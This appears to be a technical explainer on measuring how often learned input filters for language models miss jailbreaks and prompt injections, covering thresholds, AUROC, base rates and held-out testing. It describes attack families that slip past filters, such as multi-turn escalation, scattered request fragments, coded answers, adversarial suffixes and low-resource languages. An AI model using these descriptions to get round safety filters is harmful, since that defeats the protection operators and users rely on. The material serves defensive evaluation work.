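# Estimating how often learned input filters for language models miss new attacks

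## What an input filter does and which rate is being estimated

An input filter is a program that checks each prompt before it reaches a large language model and decides whether to let it through. Companies use these filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests do not always refuse them. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give an answer its developer has forbidden. Others use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document, message or tool result that the model processes for someone else. A filter's miss rate is the share of these attacks that it lets through.

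Counting the attacks a filter misses is much harder than counting what it blocks, because missed attacks are mixed in with harmless prompts in the logs. Attacks of a kind that nobody has yet recorded are the hardest to count. Makers of antivirus software and spam filters have had the same problem for decades. With language models, people also use "the miss rate" for at least four different quantities, which can differ widely for the same filter.

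### From prompt to answer

Most current filters are learned classifiers, trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. The classifier gives each prompt a score and blocks those that score above a threshold, which the owner usually picks by looking at how many harmless prompts it would block. If a prompt is blocked, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never runs. Otherwise the model receives the prompt, and it may still refuse. An attack succeeds only if the filter passes the prompt and the model then gives a harmful answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of such filters, therefore distinguish the miss rate, which is the share of attacks that the filter passes, from the attack success rate, which is the share that gets a harmful answer from the whole system.

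One small learned classifier is PromptGuard 2, which Meta released in an open-source package. It has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptGuard 2 misses 2.5% of the English-language jailbreaks in a private test set when its threshold is set to block 1% of harmless prompts. Its predecessor missed 78.8% at the same false-positive rate (the share of harmless prompts blocked), even though it scored slightly higher, 0.987 against 0.98, on the usual threshold-free measure of how well a classifier ranks attacks above harmless prompts. A miss rate therefore applies only to a filter at a stated threshold.

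A signature, by contrast, is a fixed pattern, such as a phrase or regular expression, that an analyst writes to match a known attack. A prompt either matches it or does not. Signatures need few resources and are easy to inspect, and a developer can add one within minutes of seeing a new attack, which is why Meta's package supports them alongside the classifier. But a signature misses any attack that doesn't fit its pattern. A learned classifier can catch a new prompt if the prompt resembles the training examples in the features the classifier learned, though its owner seldom knows exactly what those features are.

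Both kinds of filter work only with the text that arrives before the model runs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses this creates, using an earlier Anthropic system that had separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request across an innocuous text, and the model put them together only while answering. Others got answers in coded language that seemed innocent without the prompt. Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads the prompt together with the answer as the model produces it. In red teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system to find its weaknesses), serious breaches went from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. The change is in the expected direction, though two is a small count.

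An input filter also has no access to later turns of a conversation when it checks an early one. An attack can begin with harmless questions and move gradually toward its goal, so the first messages contain little evidence of it. Wang and colleagues ran Prompt Guard, the predecessor of PromptGuard 2, on 600 prompts from a collection of such multi-turn attacks, and it let 99.5% of them through.

### Four quantities under one name

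Take first a single attack family, that is, a group of attacks built in the same way, whatever the request they carry. Write $S(x)$ for the filter's score on prompt $x$ and $t$ for the threshold. The miss rate within family $f$ is

$$m_f = \Pr[S(x) \le t \mid x \in f],$$

and the natural estimate is the number of attacks from that family that the filter passed, divided by the number tried. In Wang and colleagues' tests Prompt Guard had a miss rate of 0% on 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet, 8% on a family that appends machine-optimised strings to the request, 42% on a family that evolves readable prompts by a genetic algorithm, and 100% on harmful requests in Bengali. An even more lopsided case is a filter that blocks text which a language model finds improbable. It stopped 38% of the attacks with machine-optimised strings, which tend to look like gibberish, and none at all from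 the other eight families.

People often want one figure for everything, and for that they need weights. If a share $w_f$ of all attacks comes from family $f$, the miss rate over the mix is

$$M = \sum_f w_f\, m_f .$$

The same filter's average changes with how the attacks are weighted. Wang and colleagues give Prompt Guard an average of 59.7% over nine families, each with equal weight. Pooling the 2,515 prompts from the same results, so that larger collections count for more, gives 49.7%. For a population that sends nine jailbreaks copied from the internet for every multi-turn attack of the kind above, the figure would be about 10%, and with those proportions reversed it would be about 90%.

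Both formulas presuppose a list of families. The missing mass is the probability that the next attack belongs to a family not on the list. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) defines it as the total probability of the elements that have not appeared in a sample of $n$ independent draws, a quantity whose best-known estimator comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. With $p_f$ for the probability that an attack comes from family $f$,

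$$U_n = \sum_{f\ \text{not among the first}\ n\ \text{attacks}} p_f .$$

The missing mass $U_n$ depends on the attackers and the record kept of them, not on the filter. A filter may catch attacks from some unrecorded families, so $U_n$ is an upper limit on what those families add to the overall miss rate. Suppose recorded families make up 97% of attacks and the filter misses 5% of those. Recorded families then contribute 4.85% to the overall miss rate, which lies between 4.85% and 7.85% because the filter may miss anywhere from none to all of the remaining 3%. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a narrower definition that sums only over unseen items in a set of interest $A$, $R_n = \sum_{x \in A} Z_n(x) P(x)$, where $Z_n(x)$ is 1 if item $x$ has not yet appeared and 0 otherwise. For a filter's owner, $A$ could be the families that defeat the filter.

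The missing mass also depends on how narrowly the families are defined. Almost all attacks are new if every distinct wording counts as its own family, and none are if all jailbreaks count as one family.

Finally there is the yield of effort. If attackers achieve $K$ successes in $N$ attempts over $H$ hours, the rates are

$$\lambda_N = 1000\,\frac{K}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_H = \frac{K}{H}.$$

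Cunningham and colleagues report one serious breach of their final system in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or 0.005 breaches per thousand attempts. They count an attack as a serious breach if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. A filter could let through many single prompts and still do well on this measure, because success on one question does not count. Attempts and hours can also rank systems differently. An intermediate version had about as many breaches per thousand queries as the classifier that reads prompt and answer together (0.00878 against 0.00885), but breaches of the intermediate version took less time to find on average.

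### A thousand attempts, worked through

Suppose 1,000 attack attempts reach a system, and 200 of them would get a harmful answer without a filter. The filter passes 50 prompts, and the model gives a harmful answer to 10 of those.

| | Model would answer | Model would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Filter blocks | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

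The raw miss rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%, and the attack success rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Of the 200 attacks the model would have answered, the filter missed 10, which is also 5%. The two miss rates match only because of the numbers chosen for this example. When they match, the filter does equally well on attacks the model would have answered and on attacks that would have failed anyway, so one can multiply the 5% miss rate by the 20% of attacks the model would answer to get the 1% attack success rate.

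Now let the model answer 30 of the 50 prompts that pass, and leave the row and column totals as they are. Anyone testing the filter alone would still report 5%, and anyone testing the model alone 20%, and the product would still be 1%. The real attack success rate is 3%, and the filter misses 30 of the 200 attacks that matter, or 15%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that face the same prompt. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each layer fails and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the rate at which both fail is

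$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2 .$$

Here $s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$ is the standard deviation of layer $i$'s result, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.20$, a correlation of 0.23 raises the rate at which both layers fail from 1% to 3%. When the failure rates are small, even a weak correlation can add more to this rate than their product does.

Positive correlation is common in practice, for the plain reason that some attacks are better than others. On the 1,000 jailbreaks from the internet, Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard, another Meta classifier, passed 56.3% when it read only the prompt. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 7.8%. Multiplying predicts an attack success rate of 4.4%; the measured rate was 6.2%. In other words a filter that blocked nearly half the attacks removed only about a fifth of the successes. (A model's answers vary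 from run to run, so such comparisons carry noise. In one family of 100 attacks, success went up from 13 to 17 after the addition of a filter, partly because the attack program writes new prompts each time.)

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *GuardrailAgent*. They measured three filters on all their attacks, and again on only the attacks that an automatic grader confirmed had drawn unsafe content from the target, ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training.

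| Filter | Missed, all attacks | Missed, attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 32.4% | 40.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 60.5% | 56.2% |

The rate doubles for GuardrailAgent, their own system, but falls slightly for OpenAI's moderation service. The bias can therefore go in either direction, and nobody can correct for it without measuring it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the formula holds only for a given set of prompts. An attacker who can rewrite a prompt until it gets past both the filter and the model is no longer drawing from that set, and no combination of separate tests predicts how well such an attacker will do. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a complete stack of seven safeguards, the estimate built from the separate parts was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell.

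### What "unseen" can mean

Claims that a filter handles unseen attacks are common, but "unseen" can mean at least five things. The mildest is new wording within a known attack family. Chang and colleagues note that prompts from one automated family differ on the surface but give the same role-play instruction. Their filter, which compares each prompt with a store of known attacks, caught nearly all of them after a few examples. Two other families, in which a second language model reworks each prompt step by step, stayed much harder to catch because prompts within each family vary widely in meaning.

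An attack can also come from a new source, meaning a dataset that the developers did not train on. The PromptGuard 2 test guarantees this kind of newness. Chennabasappa and colleagues say their private benchmark is meant to test unseen attack types, but separate datasets may contain the same widely circulated jailbreaks, so it is safest to treat the 2.5% as a figure for new sources. Testing on a new family is more demanding, because the developers must keep every example of one method of attack out of the training data. Testing on a later date, with attacks that appeared after the training data ended, combines new wording, new families and changes in who is attacking.

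Many of the attacks in published tests are optimised against the language model with no filter present, so a low miss rate on them is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack according to what the filter blocks. Even tests that do adapt may target only part of the filter. Chang and colleagues had a program swap synonyms so that prompts would no longer resemble the filter's stored attacks. More prompts got past the comparison with stored attacks, but the filter's overall detection rate rose because a separate check on the strategy of the prompt caught them. An attacker targeting the whole filter would presumably have noticed that the prompts were still being caught.

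### Whose attacks, and what becomes of the misses

The weights $w_f$ and the probabilities $p_f$ describe people, so a miss rate is meaningful only for a stated population of attackers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that an attack success rate estimates a property of a population, and is meaningful only once someone has specified what counts as success, how the harmful requests are distributed, and what conditions the attackers work under, including their resources and information.

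The measured miss rate can change a great deal with the attacker, the effort spent and the definition of a successful attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, one classifier cut the success rate of a genetic search to 3%, but let through 19% when the attacker was a language model rewriting its own prompts on a thirtieth of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate system in a paid red-teaming programme, and no participant found a single jailbreak that made it answer all the test questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, did find universal jailbreaks, which the paper defines as single strategies that work on most of the target questions in a domain.

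The measured rate also depends on the unit of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method needed only one success in 392 responses to each request, while the second had a single response. A request that succeeds with probability 0.01 per try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, about 0.98. Errors by the grader that decides whether an answer was harmful also change the rate. In the worked example above, 10 of the 50 prompts that passed were true successes, but a grader that recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others would report 9 + 4 = 13. Finally, some prompts labelled as attacks are not attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests in one well-known test set and judged that complying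 would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of them, so a filter that passes the other nine may have missed nothing.

An owner can't find the miss rate for attacks in real use by counting misses, because nothing marks a missed attack as a miss. If a filter blocked 95 attacks last week, there could have been 100 attacks and a miss rate of 5%, or 190 attacks and a miss rate of 50%. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks were in the other 99.95%.

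A second check on the model's output can expose some of the input filter's misses. Chang and colleagues designed their filter to learn from these cases by storing the prompt whenever the input check passes an attack and the output check catches it. But on the attacks that worked, the output check caught only 15.9% of what the input check had missed. An owner relying on that record would have estimated that the input check missed about 2% of those attacks, when it actually missed 13.7%.

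## Setting the threshold before counting misses

A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a filter that blocks every prompt misses no attacks. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Prompt Guard on a benchmark of prompt injections and harmless prompts. At the default threshold of 0.5, it missed 77.2% of the injections and blocked 2.9% of the harmless prompts. They had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the false-positive rate down to about 1%, which increased the miss rate to 87.2%.

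Meta's own tests had given a miss rate of 29% at the same 1%. Both the attacks and the harmless prompts were different, so a shared false-positive rate doesn't make the two figures comparable. (Some of the gap may also come from the choice of output. Prompt Guard gives separate scores for jailbreaks and injections, and Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak score after corresponding with its developers.)

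### From a false-alarm budget to a threshold

The owner first picks a budget $\alpha$, the share of harmless prompts they are willing to block. They then score a calibration set $C$ of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceed:

$$t_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{S(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the empirical quantile. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, the ten highest-scoring prompts end up above the threshold.

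Next, the owner freezes $t_\alpha$ and runs the filter on other harmless prompts, drawn from the traffic it will receive in use. The share it blocks is the realised false-positive rate, which may differ from $\alpha$. The owner runs the attacks only after measuring this rate, then calculates the miss rate $m_f$ for each family.

Researchers often don't check their thresholds on separate traffic. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the test data and write that they should have used validation data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, also sets thresholds on the test data for fifteen prompt-injection detectors and notes that this favours the detectors. The false-alarm rate can be much higher on new data than on the data used to set the threshold. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal states. It reports that one version, with a threshold that kept false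 alarms at or below 0.1% on validation data, blocked 6% of harmless prompts in the test text.

Chance alone can produce a sizeable gap. Suppose a filter blocks one of 1,000 harmless prompts, for an estimated rate of 0.1%. The exact 95% interval starts at the rate $p$ for which one or more false alarms would have a probability of only 2.5%, and ends at the rate for which one or none would:

$$1-(1-p)^{1000} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.003\%,$$

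$$(1-p)^{1000} + 1000\,p\,(1-p)^{999} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.56\%.$$

The upper end of the interval is about 220 times the lower end. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 prompts, the estimate would still be 0.1%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%. Both intervals assume that the harmless prompts are independent draws from the traffic the filter will face. That assumption tends to fail in practice, and a larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative prompts.

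### Curated prompts and real ones

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how well a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt holds up on another. They tested four detectors that use signals from inside the protected model as it processes the prompt. The main one, MTK, comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). It compares each new prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, MTK orders the references by their distance from the new prompt and takes the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless ones,

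$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j ,$$

where $m_j$ is the number of malicious references closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. If no malicious reference comes between them, the harmless ones hold ranks 1 to $k$ and the average is $(k+1)/2$. MTK then flags prompts whose ranks change from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for harmless prompts.

The other three are GradSafe, which checks how training on the prompt would change the model's parameters; HiddenDetect, which detects internal signs of refusal; and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations for MTK's reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues added a baseline filter that scores only how improbable the text is. They ran all five on four small open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve attack families. The attacks were published prompts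 that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

Each detector's threshold was set on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to allow a false-alarm rate of 5%. On 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts written by real users, MTK's false-alarm rate was 11.6% for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. On WildChat, a second collection from real users, the same thresholds gave false-alarm rates above 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

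With so few calibration prompts, an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9% would be unsurprising, but most of the rates were higher. An equally small set of ToxicChat prompts gave MTK a threshold with fewer false alarms, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the high rates. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause is probably that their harmless references include other Dolly prompts, which makes anything from Dolly look especially safe.

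When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead, the false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts returned to around 5%, but misses rose sharply. With the same filter, attacks and nominal false-alarm budget, MTK's average miss rate on Llama-2 rose from 3.5% to 43%.

The mismatch can be worse for filters that screen what an AI agent's tools return, such as database records and confirmation messages. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. One flagged output is enough to stop a task, so the filter would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks. The tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs each. If false alarms were independent, a filter could flag only about 0.3% of harmless outputs to block no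 more than 1% of such tasks. Liu found that detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to have many on a second agent benchmark, so testing a detector on one set of tool outputs gives some indication of its false alarm rate on another.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that best balanced detection and precision on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so an owner who retrains a filter can't keep the old threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector blocked 31% of harmless prompts that touched on security or system instructions, taken from public collections. Changing the threshold helped little, because most of the false alarms in the run they examined had scores of 0.9 or more.

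Broader training data can narrow the gap between the false-alarm rate a threshold is set for and the rate it produces on other kinds of text. Jacob and colleagues trained their detector with and without ordinary chat prompts, and set the threshold for 0.05% false alarms on text from applications. On chat prompts, the actual false-alarm rate was 0.06% for the version trained with them and 0.32% for the version trained without them.

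### What AUROC leaves out

The usual threshold-free measure of a filter is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate $D(\alpha)$, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-positive rate $\alpha$ as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area is

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 D(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \Pr[S(\text{attack}) > S(\text{harmless})],$$

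the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats this as a question about ranking, separate from whether a filter makes acceptable decisions to block or allow.

AUROC gives every false-positive rate the same weight. Rates from 0 to 1% make up one hundredth of the range, so a filter that catches no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate can still have an AUROC of 0.99. If every prompt in an attack family scores above 94% of harmless prompts and below the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that blocks 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks. Lowering the threshold until it blocks 7% of harmless prompts catches them all.

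Almost the same thing happened with MTK on Llama-2. One of the twelve families, SAA, adds a suffix to the harmful request, and MTK's AUROC on it was 0.942. At a realised false-positive rate of 5.4%, MTK detected 11.4% of the SAA prompts, and at 7.6% it detected all of them. The published SAA prompts shared one underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues also built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of these, and 93.5% when they removed the suffix.

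The results on Llama-3, with thresholds set on real-user prompts, show how little average AUROC says about detection at a tight budget:

| Filter on Llama-3 | Mean AUROC | Mean detection, 5% budget | Mean detection, 1% budget | SAA detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0% |
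| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Improbable text | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |

MTK's 0.962 was the highest average AUROC in the study. At a 1% budget, the linear probe's 41.6% was the highest average detection rate that any of the four internal detectors reached on any model. On Llama-2, the baseline that flags improbable text had a mean AUROC of only 0.574, yet at 1% it caught 17.1% of attacks on average, against 12.5% for MTK. The baseline caught a few attack families very reliably and most others hardly at all. The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of methods, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.

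A filter can miss an attack family for two reasons, which need different fixes. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA, so it barely ranked those attacks above harmless prompts and no sensible threshold would help. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on the same attacks, but nearly all of them scored just below the threshold. A filter's owner can distinguish the two cases by plotting each family's detection rate at false-positive rates near the budget. The second case also occurs outside SAA. At a 5% budget, 9 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but detected less than 20% of attacks on some other family with at least 50 prompts. In 8 of those 9 pairs, one such family was Zulu, which consists of harmful requests translated into that language.

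### Gains on one family, losses on others

When a filter misses a family of attacks, the obvious fix is to give it examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA, none of them from the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. After each change, they reset the threshold to give 5% false alarms. Each figure below is an average over three reference banks.

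| Model | SAA detection, control | SAA detection, SAA references | Other eleven families, control | Other eleven families, SAA references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna the repair worked, but detection of the other attack families fell by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2 it did not fall compared with the control. On Mistral the repair failed, and average detection of the other eleven families fell by about three quarters. Such side effects are plausible with MTK because new references change the ranks of every prompt, including the harmless ones that determine the threshold. A filter of another design might not have the same side effects, but its owner would have to recalibrate it and recount the misses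 in every family to find out. Testing only the repaired family would not have revealed the drop on Llama-3.

The choice of references matters even without a deliberate change. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference bank at random and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the released code with 50 random seeds, and the seed its developers had configured gave the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but a result from one seed is clearly weak evidence of what another owner would get.

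### When attacks are rare

A budget of 1% sounds strict until one considers how few prompts are attacks. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that are attacks, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. By Bayes' theorem the share of alarms that are real is

$$\Pr[\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}] = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter detects 90% of attacks but also blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. About 8% of the roughly 1,090 alarms are therefore real. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 9%, whereas a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise it to 47%. If the 0.1% came from one false alarm in 1,000 test prompts, the share of real alarms could be anywhere from about 2% to 78%, based on the interval worked out earlier.

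*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. The paper's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, 66% of alarms are real if detection is perfect, and 58% are real if the detector catches only 70% of attack records. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% of alarms are real even if detection is perfect.

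Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and that a useful system would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he compared this requirement with published tests. Several systems had rates ten to a thousand times higher, though a few came close. He acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions, and the base rate of 1 in 10,000 used here is also an assumption.

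Axelsson worried that a security officer would stop investigating because most alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later proposed waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. An input filter blocks prompts without anyone investigating, so its users care mainly about the 1,000 wrongly blocked prompts. The fact that only 8% of blocked prompts are attacks matters when the owner uses alarms for something else, such as suspending accounts or counting attacks. An owner who treats all 1,090 blocked prompts as attacks, and later finds all ten that got through, would put the miss rate at 10 in 1,100, or 0.9%, when it is really 10%.

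The prompts that pass are no more informative. In the example, 99.999% of them are harmless, but 99.99% would be harmless even if the filter blocked nothing. An owner who samples the passed traffic and finds only harmless prompts therefore learns almost nothing about the miss rate.

Jacob and colleagues start from the same imbalance. A company that screens everything sent to its model has to handle a great deal of ordinary chat, which almost never contains an injection because users have little reason to attack themselves. They therefore argue for testing at false-positive rates well below 1%. On about 24,000 test prompts, from sources they had kept out of their own detector's training data, they found these detection rates:

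| Detector | AUROC | At 1% false alarms | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Prompt Guard has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, but it detects less at a 1% false-positive rate, more at 0.1% and less at 0.05%. PromptShield, Jacob and colleagues' own detector, detects far more than either at every rate, yet its miss rate rises from 5.2% to 52.5% across the table despite a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.998. The strictest rate, 0.05%, is close to the rate at which Anthropic's final system flagged real traffic, but the results there are the least certain. Even if all 24,000 test prompts were harmless, only about a dozen at most would determine where the threshold falls. Jacob and colleagues also report that at extremely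 low false-positive rates their results varied with which examples they held back from training for validation.

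## Testing on sources, attack types and dates the filter was not trained on

Even at a well-chosen threshold, a measured miss rate underestimates how often a filter will miss new attacks if the test attacks closely resemble the training attacks. Developers often shuffle all their prompts together and hold back a random portion for testing, so most test attacks are similar to some in the training set. Filter owners worry more about attacks unlike any in that set. Testers can approximate these by training the filter without any attacks from one source, of one type or after a certain date, then testing it on those attacks.

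Testers withhold a whole dataset, a whole attack family, or everything after a certain date. They train the filter on the rest, set its threshold without looking at the withheld prompts, and then run it on those prompts. Copies of the withheld prompts left in the training data invalidate the test, and each design needs a different search for them.

| Test | What the tester withholds | Copies to remove from training | Kind of novelty |
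|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one dataset out | Every prompt from one source, including harmless ones | The same prompts in other datasets, and datasets with shared templates | A new source, with its own topics and formatting |
| Leave one family out | Every attack built in one way, from any source | Members of the family under other labels, and reworded or translated versions | A new method of attack |
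| Time-ordered | Everything after a cut-off date | Reposts that make an old attack look recent | Whatever changed by then, including the mix of attacks and ordinary use |

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The filter was a linear probe on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the shuffled prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. This gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset after training on the other 17. The AUROC for the pooled scores from all rounds was 0.912. On three other language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

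Two of the datasets consist of attempts to extract a password and use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds. Exact duplicates across datasets made up 10.5% of prompts, and all of them were harmless. These duplicates make the test slightly too easy, so removing them would probably widen the gap.

Part of the drop in AUROC may come from the pooling. Each round produces a different classifier, and a score of 0.3 needn't mean the same thing in two of them. Accuracy on single datasets avoids that problem. Six datasets came with an official test set, which allowed Fomin to compare a filter that had trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that had trained on none:

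| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The gaps range from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. On Mosscap, where every prompt is an attack, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron, which contains no attacks, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be noise.

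All these accuracies use a threshold of 0.5, where the filter blocked 6.8% of harmless prompts across the left-out tests. Fomin also raised the threshold until the filter blocked only 0.4% of them. It then missed 54.2% of plain harmful requests, 79.6% of jailbreaks and 88.5% of attempts to extract hidden information. Miss rates this high are hard to predict from an AUROC of 0.912.

Detection also depends heavily on the underlying model. One withheld dataset, InjecAgent, contains injections hidden in the results of software tools. The filter built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of them, while the filter built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

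### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can score well on the benchmark without learning much about attacks, because six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. If it recognises an Enron email, for example, it can label the email harmless without checking for an injection. This works in a shuffled test because the training set contains other Enron emails. When the tester withholds Enron from training, much of the remaining email text comes from collections of email attacks, which may be why the filter flagged so many ordinary emails.

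To see whether datasets were that easy to recognise, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. Guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using the model's raw activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a long list of features, each ideally corresponding to one concept.

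Fomin then measured how much the attack filter's features depended on particular datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with every dataset in training, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight with dataset $i$ left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means the weight depends almost entirely on one dataset, and a negative value means the weight changes sign, so that evidence of an attack becomes evidence of harmlessness or the reverse. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. The count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out a single dataset.

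Deleting all 14 of these shortcut features changed the average AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carry much the same information, and Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A more informative experiment was to remove the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. This lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by an average of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help identify attacks too. Changes on single datasets were much larger, ranging from a gain of 21.4 points on one collection of email injections to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

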